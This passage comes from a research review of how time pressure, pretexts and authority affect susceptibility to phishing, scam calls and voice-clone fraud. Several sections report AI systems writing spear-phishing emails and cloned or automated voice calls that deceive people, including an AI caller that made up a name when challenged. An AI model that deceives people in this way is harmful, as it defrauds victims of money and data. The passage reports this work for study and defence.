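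Some people complied without knowing it. The researchers asked half of the participants whether they would "prefer not to decline" the offer, and a third of them said yes, which signed them up. Only about half of those people later said they had accepted. An opinion rating would not have detected this compliance.

### A few more seconds

If hurry causes mistakes, extra time should prevent some of them. In *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues tested short delays with 1,320 people who believed they were checking whether the links in 15 emails worked. Three of the emails were phishing. One group got no warning. The others got a warning showing the link's true address when they moved the pointer over a suspicious link. In some versions, the link did not work for the first two to five seconds.

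People who saw no warning clicked on 87.5 per cent of the phishing links. That fell to 50.5 per cent with a warning and 42.2 per cent with a warning and a delay, so the warning itself accounted for most of the reduction. Requiring people to click on the true address inside the warning reduced phishing clicks slightly more than a delay did, and combining the two reduced them most.

Varying the delay between two and five seconds made no detectable difference. If the benefit came from having more time to think, five seconds should have helped more than two. The delay may instead work by interrupting a habit, in which case a short pause would work about as well as a longer one. The experiment is less informative about how many people would click at home, since 59 per cent of participants said they had clicked because they felt safe in a research study.

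A pause does not always help. Bogliacino and colleagues gave some participants a "cool down", a page that summarised their choice and asked them to confirm it. This reduced contradictory choices slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant. A person who has just made a choice for a bad reason may confirm it for the same reason.

Delays can even be a means of manipulation when they are imposed only on people who try to refuse. In an earlier experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, participants heard that the researchers had signed them up for a data-protection plan, which they could accept or decline. Only 11 per cent accepted when declining was easy. In the most aggressive version, people who tried to decline had to get through up to three screens of information, each with a ten-second countdown, and 42 per cent accepted. Many others gave up on the survey, and counting them as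 refusals lowers the figure to 37 per cent. This correction addresses the same problem that missed deadlines caused in the cooperation research. The aggressive version also used other tactics, so the countdowns don't explain the whole increase.

Reminders may help people who are distracted. *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing* (Lawson, 2025) describes research by Milena Head and her team at McMaster University, who found that people became much worse at spotting suspicious messages while multitasking. Well-timed cues, such as pop-up reminders, improved detection. The pressure in that study was mental load, so it doesn't show whether a reminder would help someone who believes her savings are disappearing.

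### Days to change one's mind

Consumer law has long given some buyers days to change their minds. In the UK and the EU, people who buy online or by telephone can usually cancel within 14 days. In the US, a federal rule gives people three business days to cancel many sales made at their homes. Lawmakers introduced such rights partly because of high-pressure doorstep selling.

It is hard to tell how much these rights help. Jeff Sovern, an American law professor, surveyed businesses about them and reported in 2014 that few customers cancelled. This could mean that most buyers were satisfied, that they didn't know their rights, or that they didn't want to admit a mistake. The rights are also of little use against fraud, because the buyer has to be able to find the seller afterwards.

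### Holding the payment

Since 30 October 2024, UK law has allowed, but not required, banks to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. Banks can use the time to contact the customer or the police.

Singapore goes further with its Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025. Police who believe someone is about to pay a scammer can order banks to restrict that person's transactions, even if the person insists on paying. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times. In October 2025, major banks in Singapore also began to reject an online transfer, or hold it for 24 hours, if the transfer would take more than half the money out of an account with at least S$50,000.

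A hold defeats the caller's ten-minute deadline only if the victim uses the time to find out the truth. Fraudsters often coach their victims to tell the bank that a payment is for building work or a relative. If the woman keeps talking to the caller overnight, the hold gives him more time to talk to her as well as giving her more time to decide. Singapore's 30-day orders are meant for victims who still believe the story after the police have told them it is false.

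There appears to be no evaluation comparing losses with and without these holds. A before-and-after comparison would be misleading in the UK, because banks had to start reimbursing most victims of such transfers, up to £85,000, on 7 October 2024, three weeks before the new power took effect. This gave banks another reason to stop fraud. The number of payments held is a poor measure of the losses prevented, since some held payments are genuine and some victims try again through another bank.

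Researchers with access to bank records could get a better answer by comparing fraud losses in accounts just below and just above the threshold in Singapore's rule for large accounts. An account with S$49,000 is much like one with S$51,000, but only the second is subject to the automatic hold. The researchers would have to check whether fraudsters had learned to avoid the hold by taking slightly less than half the money, or by having victims move it in stages over several days.

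## Phishing field experiments and click data

In the laboratory studies of phishing, people knew they were there to judge emails. Many employers run a more realistic test by sending their staff fake phishing emails during an ordinary working week and recording who clicks. Researchers have used these records to study whether urgency makes people click, and have run similar trials to see how well AI writes phishing emails.

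### What a simulated campaign measures

A security team, or a company it hires, writes an email around a pretext (a made-up reason for getting in touch, such as a missed delivery). Each recipient gets a different link, so the team can see who clicked and when. The link usually opens a page that reveals the test and gives advice. In some campaigns, it first opens an imitation login page, so the team can see who enters a password. Many employers also give staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and the team counts the reports.

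Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied the logs of 17 campaigns at a large university. The campaigns sent 192,840 emails to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked the link in 12.5 per cent of the emails and reported 5.6 per cent. In campaigns that tracked login details, 3.0 per cent of recipients entered them.

The gap between clicks and passwords matters because a click alone often does no damage. An attacker who wants to get into an account needs several things to happen in turn, and the chance of success is the product

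P(open) × P(click | open) × P(enter password | click) × P(password works | entered),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose 35 per cent of recipients open an email, 36 per cent of those click, and 24 per cent of those who click enter a password. The attacker then has passwords from 3 per cent of recipients, about the same as at the university. If half of the accounts also require a code that he can't get, he can enter the accounts of only 1.5 per cent.

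A change to the email can also increase clicks while lowering the share of clickers who enter their passwords. An alarming subject line might attract more clicks but gain the attacker few extra passwords if most of the additional clickers become suspicious at the login page. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* describes a mid-sized university where 44.3 per cent of users clicked on at least one phishing email, but only 18.6 per cent entered valid login details.

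Clicks are also easy to miscount. Security software sometimes opens a link to check it, and a cautious employee may open one out of curiosity. Someone who never saw the email counts as having resisted it.

Even a low click rate can be dangerous for an employer. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* gives median click rates of 1.4 per cent for simulated phishing by email and 2 per cent for simulations by phone. If each of 200 employees independently has a 1.4 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.986²⁰⁰, or 94 per cent. A fraudster who targets one person's savings doesn't benefit from this effect.

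### Authority against urgency

Field evidence is mixed on whether urgency makes phishing especially effective, though security advice often treats it as the phisher's main tactic. *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a field experiment on training, describes urgency cues as especially deceitful because they distract people from the signs that a message is fake.

Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, analysed nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees over six weeks. They rated each email for authority and urgency cues, and found that authority mattered more than urgency. This fits the two-route theories, which give authority cues a large role, and it suggests that the caller's claim to be from the bank may be more persuasive than his ten-minute deadline.

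The number of employees makes each email's click rate precise. Even if an email went to only a ninth of the staff, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. The evidence about urgency is weaker, because urgency varied only from email to email, and there were just nine emails, which also differed in other ways.

Suppose that five of the nine were urgent and four were not, and that click rates varied between emails for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference between the urgent and the other emails would have a standard error of

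10 × √(1/5 + 1/4) = 6.7 points,

which gives a margin of error of about 13 points. Adding another 60,000 employees would barely reduce it, whereas adding more emails would.

Other studies have the same weakness, so it isn't surprising that they disagree. *Social engineering and organisational dependencies in phishing* reports a simulation that used five emails and had 56,000 participants at a multinational financial organisation. Social proof, meaning signs that other people are doing the same thing, worked best, followed by authority and then scarcity. But according to Raywood Burke's *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*, a 2020 study by De Bona and Paci found urgency more effective than authority.

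### A threat to students' courses

*Got Phished?* (Goel, Williams and Dincelli, 2017) makes a better case for pressure. The researchers sent harmless phishing emails to 7,225 undergraduates. Some emails threatened a loss, such as a course registration or help with tuition fees, while others offered a gain, such as an iPad or a gift card. Among students who received the threat to course registration, 37.3 per cent clicked, compared with an average of 13.3 per cent across the trial.

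The threat clearly worked, but the trial doesn't show how much of its success came from time pressure. Students need their courses, expect messages about registration and would suffer if they lost a place. An offer of a free iPad is less believable and easier to ignore. Isolating the effect of time pressure would require sending the same registration email with and without a deadline.

### Scarcity words in real attacks

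Simulations also leave out the emails that criminals write. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (van der Heijden and Allodi, 2019) studied real attacks on customers of a large European financial organisation. Customers forwarded suspicious emails to the organisation, which separately counted visits to some of the fake websites. The researchers matched the two sets of records and based their main analysis on 38 emails with click counts. For each email, a program counted the words it associated with scarcity, authority and four other principles of influence.

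Each additional scarcity word was associated with about 2 per cent more clicks. The model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, so ten extra words multiply the expected number of clicks by e^(0.02 × 10), or about 1.22. Authority words had almost no effect once the model included the other principles and the sender's address. The researchers suggest that a bank already has so much authority that authority words add little to an email imitating one.

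The estimate for scarcity is uncertain. The researchers used Poisson regression, which assumes a particular amount of random variation in counts. For example, an email expected to get 50 clicks should usually get between about 36 and 64. The unexplained variation was about 27 times what the method assumes, so the standard margins of error are too small by a factor of about √27, or 5. When the researchers re-estimated the effect on many random resamples of the emails, with all six principles in the model, the effect of one scarcity word ranged from a 3 per cent decrease to a 5 per cent increase.

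More emails would not fix two other problems. The researchers did not know how many people had received each email, so one could look persuasive just because criminals had sent it widely. The program also counted "charge" and "debit" as scarcity words, though an email can use them to threaten a cost without suggesting that time is short.

### Why a deadline can both help and hurt

An average effect may be weak because people react in opposite ways. In *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 American workers to judge up to eight AI-written phishing emails each. The participants knew the emails were simulations. Afterwards, they explained what made the most and least convincing ones seem believable or suspicious.

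Of the 82 comments on urgency, 43 (52.4 per cent) were favourable, meaning that urgency made the email more convincing, and 39 were unfavourable. One person found a warning about a 48-hour limit realistic, while another took any sign of pressure as a reason to look for a trick. Opinions on other features were less divided. About 76 per cent of comments on rewards and favours were favourable, compared with 24 per cent of comments on what the email asked people to do.

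These participants had no reason to hurry, and someone who calls a deadline suspicious in a survey may still obey one at work. But if people split the same way over real emails, a fraudster could profit from urgency even when it doesn't raise the average click rate. He gains if the deadline hurries some people into entering a password and puts off only those who would have left at the login page anyway. The deadline hurts him, though, if the people it alarms report the email and their employer blocks it for everyone.

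### Under a minute from opening to entering data

The 2024 edition of Verizon's report puts the median time for people to fall for a phishing email at less than 60 seconds. They typically clicked 21 seconds after opening the email and entered their data 28 seconds later. An encounter can therefore be much shorter than the chats in persuasion experiments, and a warning that arrives five minutes later is often too late.

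These people acted quickly, but that doesn't prove that urgency made them act. Suppose 1,000 people open an email with a deadline, and another 1,000 open the same email without one. If 50 people in each group enter their data, after a median of 49 seconds in both groups, the deadline has had no effect, even though the victims who saw it were fast. If 100 people in the first group had entered their data instead, with the same median time, the deadline would have doubled the number of victims without changing their speed.

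Verizon's figure measures the time from opening the email to entering data, so it also leaves out everyone who didn't fall for the email, including people who thought for five minutes and then deleted it. If careful people are slower and more likely to refuse, the victims will look hurried whatever the email says.

People often act quickly on messages that don't threaten them. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) reports a test in which 450 students received an email that promised a reward. Of the 419 who opened it, 83 per cent clicked, which is 78 per cent of all recipients. Almost all of the arts, humanities and social science students clicked, often within minutes. Another email in the same project threatened to cancel accounts. Among engineering and IT students, 22 per cent clicked on the threat, compared with 74 per cent for the reward. The emails differed in other ways too, but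 the results suggest that fast clicking doesn't require a threat.

### The pretext and the person

Trials of anti-phishing training send the same large workforce several emails with different pretexts, so they can show how much clicking depends on the email and how much on the person.

Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues ran one of the largest phishing field experiments at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, and published it in 2025 as *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees, randomly assigned to different kinds of training or to none. Training lowered the failure rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. The pretext used in the email made a much bigger difference. 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent clicked on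 one about a change to the vacation policy.

This comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it compares the gap between two extreme emails with an average effect of training. Still, the vacation email is informative about pressure, because employees can want to know about their holidays without being rushed.

More than half of the staff clicked at least once during the trial, which could happen even if none of them were unusually gullible. If everyone had the same 8 per cent chance of clicking on each of the ten emails, about 57 per cent would click at least once (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

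*User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018) helps to explain why click rates differ so much between pretexts. In four and a half years of phishing exercises at a workplace, people were more likely to click when the pretext fitted their own work. An email about an unpaid invoice, for instance, seems more natural to someone who pays invoices.

In the logs that Hydari and colleagues studied, people who had clicked on one simulated phishing email clicked on the next 20.0 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for people who had not. Either some people are always more likely to click, or clicking changes what they do next.

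A made-up workforce shows how the first explanation alone can produce a gap. Suppose a fifth of the staff click on 30 per cent of simulated emails, the rest click on 8 per cent, and these rates never change. The overall click rate is 12.4 per cent, almost the same as at the university. People who clicked on one email click on the next 19 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for people who did not.

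After adjusting for such lasting differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click raises the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, so the advice page people saw after clicking did not make them safer on average. The increase was larger when two successive emails used similar cues. It largely disappeared when the advice page appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or explicitly encouraged people to report suspicious emails. The researchers did not assign these pages at random, so other differences between the campaigns may have contributed.

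*Informing, simulating experience, or both* reports an experiment at a Dutch ministry in which both information and a practice phishing email substantially reduced the share of staff who gave away their passwords. This matters more than an equal reduction in clicks would, because giving away a password is closer to the harm.

### AI-written emails in a small trial

If phishing emails work best when they fit the recipient, AI could make phishing more dangerous by tailoring them cheaply. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Spear phishing targets a particular person or group. The researchers randomly divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different type of email. A generic control email drew clicks from 12 per cent of its group, an email by human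 experts from 54 per cent, fully automated AI emails from 54 per cent, and AI emails that a person could correct before sending from 56 per cent. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates.

With about 25 people in each group, these percentages are imprecise. A rate of 54 per cent matches 14 clicks among 26 people. The Wilson interval, which works well for small groups, is

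[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 14/26 and n = 26, it runs from 35 to 71 per cent. For the control group, 3 clicks among 25 people give an interval from 4 to 30 per cent.

The AI emails almost certainly did better than the control email, but the trial provides little evidence on whether AI matches human experts. The observed difference between AI and experts was zero, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way.

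The control email was an adapted spam message with only a slight connection to the recipient, while the AI emails referred to each person's own work. The large gap in clicks therefore combines the effects of who wrote the email, how personal it was and what it offered. Everyone in the experts' group received the same email, so the comparison between AI and experts did not measure writing skill alone. The experts' email and a published example of an AI email both mentioned an application deadline, but the researchers did not test the effect of either deadline.

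The setting may have raised all four rates, because participants had signed up for a study and expected targeted marketing emails, which gave them some reason to trust what they received. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the real rates could be higher, since only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up and some people may not have checked their email. But the researchers counted clicking on the phishing link as activity, so leaving out inactive people would remove only people who hadn't clicked and would automatically raise the rate.

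### AI against human researchers on a larger scale

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 7,741 recipients at a university. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.9 per cent of recipients, and it made little difference whether people or AI had written them. The click rate was 10.0 per cent for emails personalised by AI and 24.2 per cent for those personalised by hand.

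The equal results for generic emails suggest that, at least with these models, AI added little by writing more fluently. Its advantage came from tailoring the emails, but the human researchers tailored them more than twice as well, unlike in the small trial, where the results were tied.

The AI models probably explain part of the result. Czybik and colleagues ran openly available models on their own computers without optimizing them, and today's leading models are much more capable. The participants were also harder to deceive. According to *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, they had all received security training and knew in advance that they were in a study.

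Click rates were highest among people with a low to medium amount of public information, so more information did not always help the attacker. People with a large public presence may be more careful, or a longer profile may give an AI more chances to include a wrong detail. The survey by Francia and colleagues partly supports the second explanation. Participants said that wrong or vague details had made them suspicious, as when an email mentioned lesson plans to someone who didn't use them. But the share of emails whose link participants said they would open still rose with the amount of workplace detail the AI had, from 32 per cent at the lowest level to 43 per cent at the highest.

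Smaller studies found differences in the same direction. Maroni (2026), a thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, found that personalised AI emails drew many more clicks and that the relevance of the topic was a decisive factor. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024; published in a journal in August 2026) was a pilot study of text messages with 25 participants. They said they would click on 28 per cent of the messages by GPT-4 and 21 per cent of those by student writers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Messages about their jobs did better than those about their hobbies or social media posts.

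### Trials with older adults

Fraud against older people is a particular worry, but few trials have sent them AI-written phishing. In 2025, Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen published *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, which includes a test of AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers. About 11 per cent fell for the emails. If that was 12 people, the Wilson interval is about 6 to 18 per cent.

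The two trials recruited different kinds of people and sent them different emails, so comparing this result with the 54 per cent in the earlier trial does not show that older people are safer. The newer trial also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can deceive older adults but not whether AI makes phishing more effective.

*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* directly compared people of different ages using researcher-written emails. Each participant received 60 simulated phishing emails over 30 days, from a pool of 120 that drew on six principles of influence, including authority and scarcity. Older participants were more vulnerable. With 120 emails instead of nine, this kind of design could separate the effect of a tactic from the peculiarities of a single email much better than the workplace studies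 could.

Age may also change which tactics work. Van der Heijden and Allodi cite research by Oliveira and colleagues in which younger adults were more susceptible to scarcity and older adults to reciprocity, feeling obliged to return a favour. A test of high-pressure fraud that recruited only students might therefore overestimate how well scarcity works on older adults.

### The price of a click

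Cost may give fraudsters a reason to use AI, even with a 24.2 per cent rate for human-personalised emails. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalising an email with AI at about three US cents. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per person to do the same work by hand for four people.

At a click rate of 10.0 per cent, an attacker needs about 1,000 AI emails to get 100 clicks, which would cost about $30. A person whose emails get a 24.2 per cent click rate needs only 413, but at 34 minutes each, these would take 234 hours, or nearly six working weeks. The comparison is rough because it combines two different studies and assumes there are enough suitable targets. It also leaves out the work of turning clicks into money.

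Even so, the saving is so large that the AI could be much less persuasive than a human writer and still be the better choice for a fraudster. In that case, a test that scored only the click rate per email would rank the human writer first.

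## Telephone and face-to-face deception experiments

Live contact shortens decision time even when the caller sets no deadline. Someone who receives a phishing email can ask a colleague about it before responding, but a caller expects an answer within a second or two. A woman who hears over the telephone that thieves are emptying her account has to reply before she has worked out what she thinks.

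Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson give this as one reason why telephone scams can be more effective than phishing emails. A caller can also adapt to questions, such as by making up a reason on the spot if the woman asks why the bank hasn't written to her. Hanging up to check is also harder than closing an email, because it is rude if the caller is honest and feels risky if he might be right about the thieves.

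A conversation lets the target ask questions, and one wrong answer can end the call. Evidence is mixed on whether phone or email works better. Verizon's median click rate was slightly higher for phone simulations than for email simulations. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) reports the opposite, with a success rate of 6.6 per cent for phone pretexts and 48.3 per cent for emails. Distrust was the most common reason for refusing the phone requests. However, the percentages for single pretexts are consistent with groups of only 12 people, and participants answered yes or no to prepared examples, which probably removed much of the pressure of a real call.

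### An order from an unknown doctor

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published a study of obedience to telephoned orders. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a man calling himself Dr Smith rang 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. He said he would arrive in about ten minutes to sign the order and wanted the drug to be working by then. The label gave a maximum dose of 10 mg. The researchers had invented the drug, and the capsules were harmless.

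Hospital rules did not allow nurses to take such orders by phone, and none of them knew the caller. Even so, 21 of the 22 set out to give the dose before an observer stopped them. The researchers also asked 33 other nurses and student nurses what they would do in the same situation, and 31 said they would refuse. Studies that ask people whether they would fall for a fraud may therefore badly underestimate how many would.

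In an experiment that Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson reported in 1977, by contrast, only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give an overdose ordered by a caller. The drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well, and they could talk to colleagues as they normally would. Simply Psychology relays the explanation that nurses who know what an overdose does can more easily justify defying a doctor.

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much came from knowing the drug and how much from being able to consult someone. The woman on the phone lacks both protections, because she doesn't know whether banks really use "safe" accounts and the caller keeps her from asking anyone.

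### Office keys and infected computers

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullee, Montoya and colleagues had 31 "offenders" visit the offices of 118 employees and, following a script, ask them to hand over their office keys. Of the employees who had received no warning about such tricks, 62.5 per cent gave up their keys, compared with 37.0 per cent of those who had been warned. Half of the offenders relied on authority, which made no detectable difference. This differs from the phishing simulations in which authority worked best, though 118 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

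In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, the same research group (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) then had four students phone 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The callers said that the person's computer was sending spam and asked them to download and run a program to fix it. They used a script that contained no threat or deadline, and assured people that there was nothing to be ashamed of, that three others had had the same problem that morning, and that the repair would take two or three minutes.

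Some of the researchers had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a printed reminder, either one or two weeks earlier. The table shows how many ran the program.

| Warning | People called | Ran the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 12 (46%) |
| One week earlier | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 (55%) |

Bullée and colleagues conclude that warnings work only in the short term. The University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) gives the call's success rate as 40 per cent, which matches the rate across all 48 people, warned and unwarned.

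It is less certain that the warning's effect faded than the percentages suggest. The Wilson interval is 2 to 38 per cent for the one-week group and 28 to 79 per cent for the two-week group. The researchers used a chi-squared test, which is unreliable for groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which counts every way the results could have turned out, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for each of the two comparisons with the one-week group, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

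The warned and unwarned groups are also hard to compare. The researchers planned to warn two-thirds of the staff, but counted anyone who couldn't remember the materials as unwarned. This helps explain why more than half of the people called are in the unwarned group. People who remember a leaflet may be more careful to begin with. Whole departments also received the leaflet together, so a cautious department could have made the one-week warning look effective.

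The key experiment is better evidence that warnings help than that their effect fades, though it is reasonable to expect fading. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's overview of this research, says that a single round of training is not enough, but that repeating the same message doesn't work either.

The unwarned group matters more for the question of pressure, because nearly half of them ran a stranger's program after a short, friendly call without threats. They had to answer at once, but the caller gave them no reason to fear a delay.

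### Ten recorded messages

In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues report a much larger trial, in which they rang the work phones of 3,000 Arizona State University staff during one working week in March 2017. The staff did not know about the study. A recorded message asked them to press 1 to continue and then type the last four digits of their Social Security number, which criminals can use for identity theft. The system recorded whether they typed anything, but not the digits themselves.

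The researchers tested ten versions of the call, each on 300 randomly chosen people. Some people typed false digits, so the researchers left out those who later said the scam had not convinced them and called the rest "possibly tricked".

| Pretext | What the phone displayed | Possibly tricked |
|---|---|---|
| Update tax details to get paid on Friday | Local number and the name of an invented payroll office | 10.3% |
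| Update tax details to get paid on Friday | Local number | 7.0% |
| Performance bonus | Local number | 6.0% |
| Tax lawsuit (six versions) | Washington, toll-free or local number | 0.7–4.0% |
| Unclaimed tax refund | Washington number | 0.3% |

The calls that claimed to come from the university deceived people much more often than those that claimed to come from the tax authority. The pretext mattered even when both calls displayed a local number. One version of the lawsuit call did so and deceived 2.0 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for the matching payroll call, a gap of 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3. The local number could also explain part of the university calls' overall advantage. Several people who rejected the tax calls said the tax authority would never ring like that.

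All ten calls used the same urgent wording, including "urgent notice", "final notice" and a demand for immediate action, yet their success rates ranged from 0.3 to 10.3 per cent. Urgent wording wasn't enough by itself. The refund message was the only one to give a deadline in days, saying that the money would expire within three, and it had the lowest success rate. The trial had no version without urgency, so it can't show whether a calmer payroll message would have done better or worse. Fear and reward worked about equally well, with success rates of 3.8 and 3.2 per cent.

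Tu and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that false caller ID is "incredibly effective". Adding the payroll office's name to the display raised the number of people possibly tricked from 21 to 31, an increase that could be due to chance. In the lawsuit calls, however, the count was higher with the toll-free number than with the Washington number, 12 people compared with 2.

These rates are lower than the 46 per cent in the Dutch experiment mainly because they include everyone the system rang, and most calls went to voicemail. Of the 256 people who pressed 1 to continue, 148 (58 per cent) went on to type digits. Those people had already shown some interest, so this figure doesn't measure how likely an ordinary listener was to comply either. The calls also lacked a live caller who could answer questions or object when someone tried to hang up.

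### An AI caller

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested voice phishing ("vishing") calls made entirely by an AI. They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant had a page of company information, some of it sensitive, and took three calls. Two callers had harmless requests. The third tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number or the secretary's password or Social Security number, all of them made up.

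The researchers ran the experiment in four rounds of 60 people, with a stronger warning each time. In total, 52 per cent of participants disclosed the sensitive item. The table gives the share who disclosed each item, taken from the published version, *Sounds Vishy* (2025).

| Instructions to the secretary | Executive's number | Social Security number | Password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 90% | 70% | 70% | 77% |
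| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 85% | 50% | 40% | 58% |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 40% | 40% | 35% | 38% |
| The company has suffered attacks by phone | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% |

Disclosure of the executive's number fell most when the instructions listed direct phone numbers as sensitive. Many people in the earlier rounds may not have realised that the number was confidential, which is a different failure from giving in to pressure. The researchers recruited participants separately for each round instead of assigning them to warnings at random, but differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

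The AI scam calls averaged 109 seconds. The successful ones averaged 92, so a minute and a half was long enough for an AI to extract a password. These averages imply that the unsuccessful calls lasted about 127 seconds on average. Each extra 30 seconds was associated with roughly half the odds of success. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that longer calls give people more chances to notice the deception. But resistance may have caused the length, because calls ended soon after the caller succeeded, while doubtful participants kept them going with questions.

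Of the 116 people who disclosed nothing, 48 deflected the AI caller, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email, and the AI then stopped trying. These people might have refused to disclose anything to any caller, or a more persistent one might have persuaded them. Others caught the AI in a lie. When one participant asked for the name of the chief executive, whom the AI claimed to know, it made up a name, and the participant ended the call.

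The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of urgency because the callers asked for three items that differ too much for a fair comparison. The caller who wanted the executive's number mentioned an urgent business matter and succeeded 61 per cent of the time. The caller who wanted the password conveyed mild urgency and succeeded 44 per cent of the time. A reassuring caller who claimed to be from human resources got the Social Security number 50 per cent of the time.

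Playing a role probably made people more willing to disclose. The secretary's job was to help callers, the data belonged to nobody, and a mistake had no consequences for the participant. On the other hand, the AI often paused for about two seconds before replying and sometimes interrupted, handicaps that newer systems have reduced. After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82 per cent of participants said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges, and many of them must have given the information anyway.

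Figueiredo and colleagues had no human callers for comparison because they could not spare people to make hundreds of calls. Their 52 per cent result therefore shows that an AI can carry out this kind of fraud in a role-play, but not whether it does so better or worse than a person.

### AI voices and human voices

Experiments from 2026 compare AI and human voices by testing listeners rather than making live calls. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the openings of scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long. Human and AI voices read the same scripts, and listeners correctly identified whether the speaker was human or AI only 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. The study used two human and two AI voices, so the result may depend on those particular speakers. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign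 to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes an experiment in which warnings made listeners more cautious about Scottish-sounding AI voices but no better at telling which voices were real.

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. In it, 4,100 American adults each heard or read one call, made with one of six AI voice systems or a human voice, and said whether they would comply. Across the five scams, 16.5 per cent of answers to the AI versions were "yes" or "unsure". The rate was highest, at 36.1 per cent, for a cloned voice posing as the listener's sister in trouble. Requests posing as Mastercard or Gmail support had much lower rates.

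The title of the researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, overstates the evidence. The best AI voices matched human ones in listeners' ratings, but nobody had to answer a caller, and counting "unsure" as compliance raises the compliance rate. The results could also understate compliance, since people under live pressure may do what they say they would refuse, as Hofling's experiment with nurses suggests.

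Listeners' ratings of each caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded. People were unsurprisingly more willing to comply with calls they found persuasive, but the result also fits the AI caller experiment, in which people who suspected the caller was an AI often helped it anyway. Teaching the public to hang up and ring back may therefore protect them better than teaching them to recognise artificial voices.

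### One day in March 2019

One of the earliest reported frauds with a cloned voice took place in March 2019. Catherine Stupp reported it in *The Wall Street Journal* that August, citing the victim's insurer, Euler Hermes. The head of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed to be his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier €220,000 (about $243,000) within an hour. The British executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and sent the money.

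The caller rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the payment. He rang a third time later that day to ask for another transfer. By then the British executive had noticed that the reimbursement hadn't arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, so he refused. The first payment had already gone, and it moved from Hungary to Mexico and then to other places.

The survey *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) gives the same loss and the same route for the money, but identifies the victim as the company's finance chief. The claim that software produced the voice comes from the insurer, and investigators identified no suspects. A skilled impressionist could instead have produced the voice.

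The executive had about an hour to decide, and he believed the caller for less than a day, which was long enough for one payment but not a second. An opinion survey a week later would have found no lasting effect. Besides the deadline, the fraud needed the familiar voice and authority of a boss to make the request plausible.

A larger fraud in Hong Kong took longer and did not depend on a single hurried act. In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's finance chief in Britain. He suspected phishing until he joined a video meeting with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fake. He then made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million (about $25 million) and discovered the fraud only when he later checked with head office. According to the Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had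 prepared the video in advance, so it could not respond to him. Seeing the fake faces gave him a reason to trust the messages that followed.

### Cost, reach and persuasiveness

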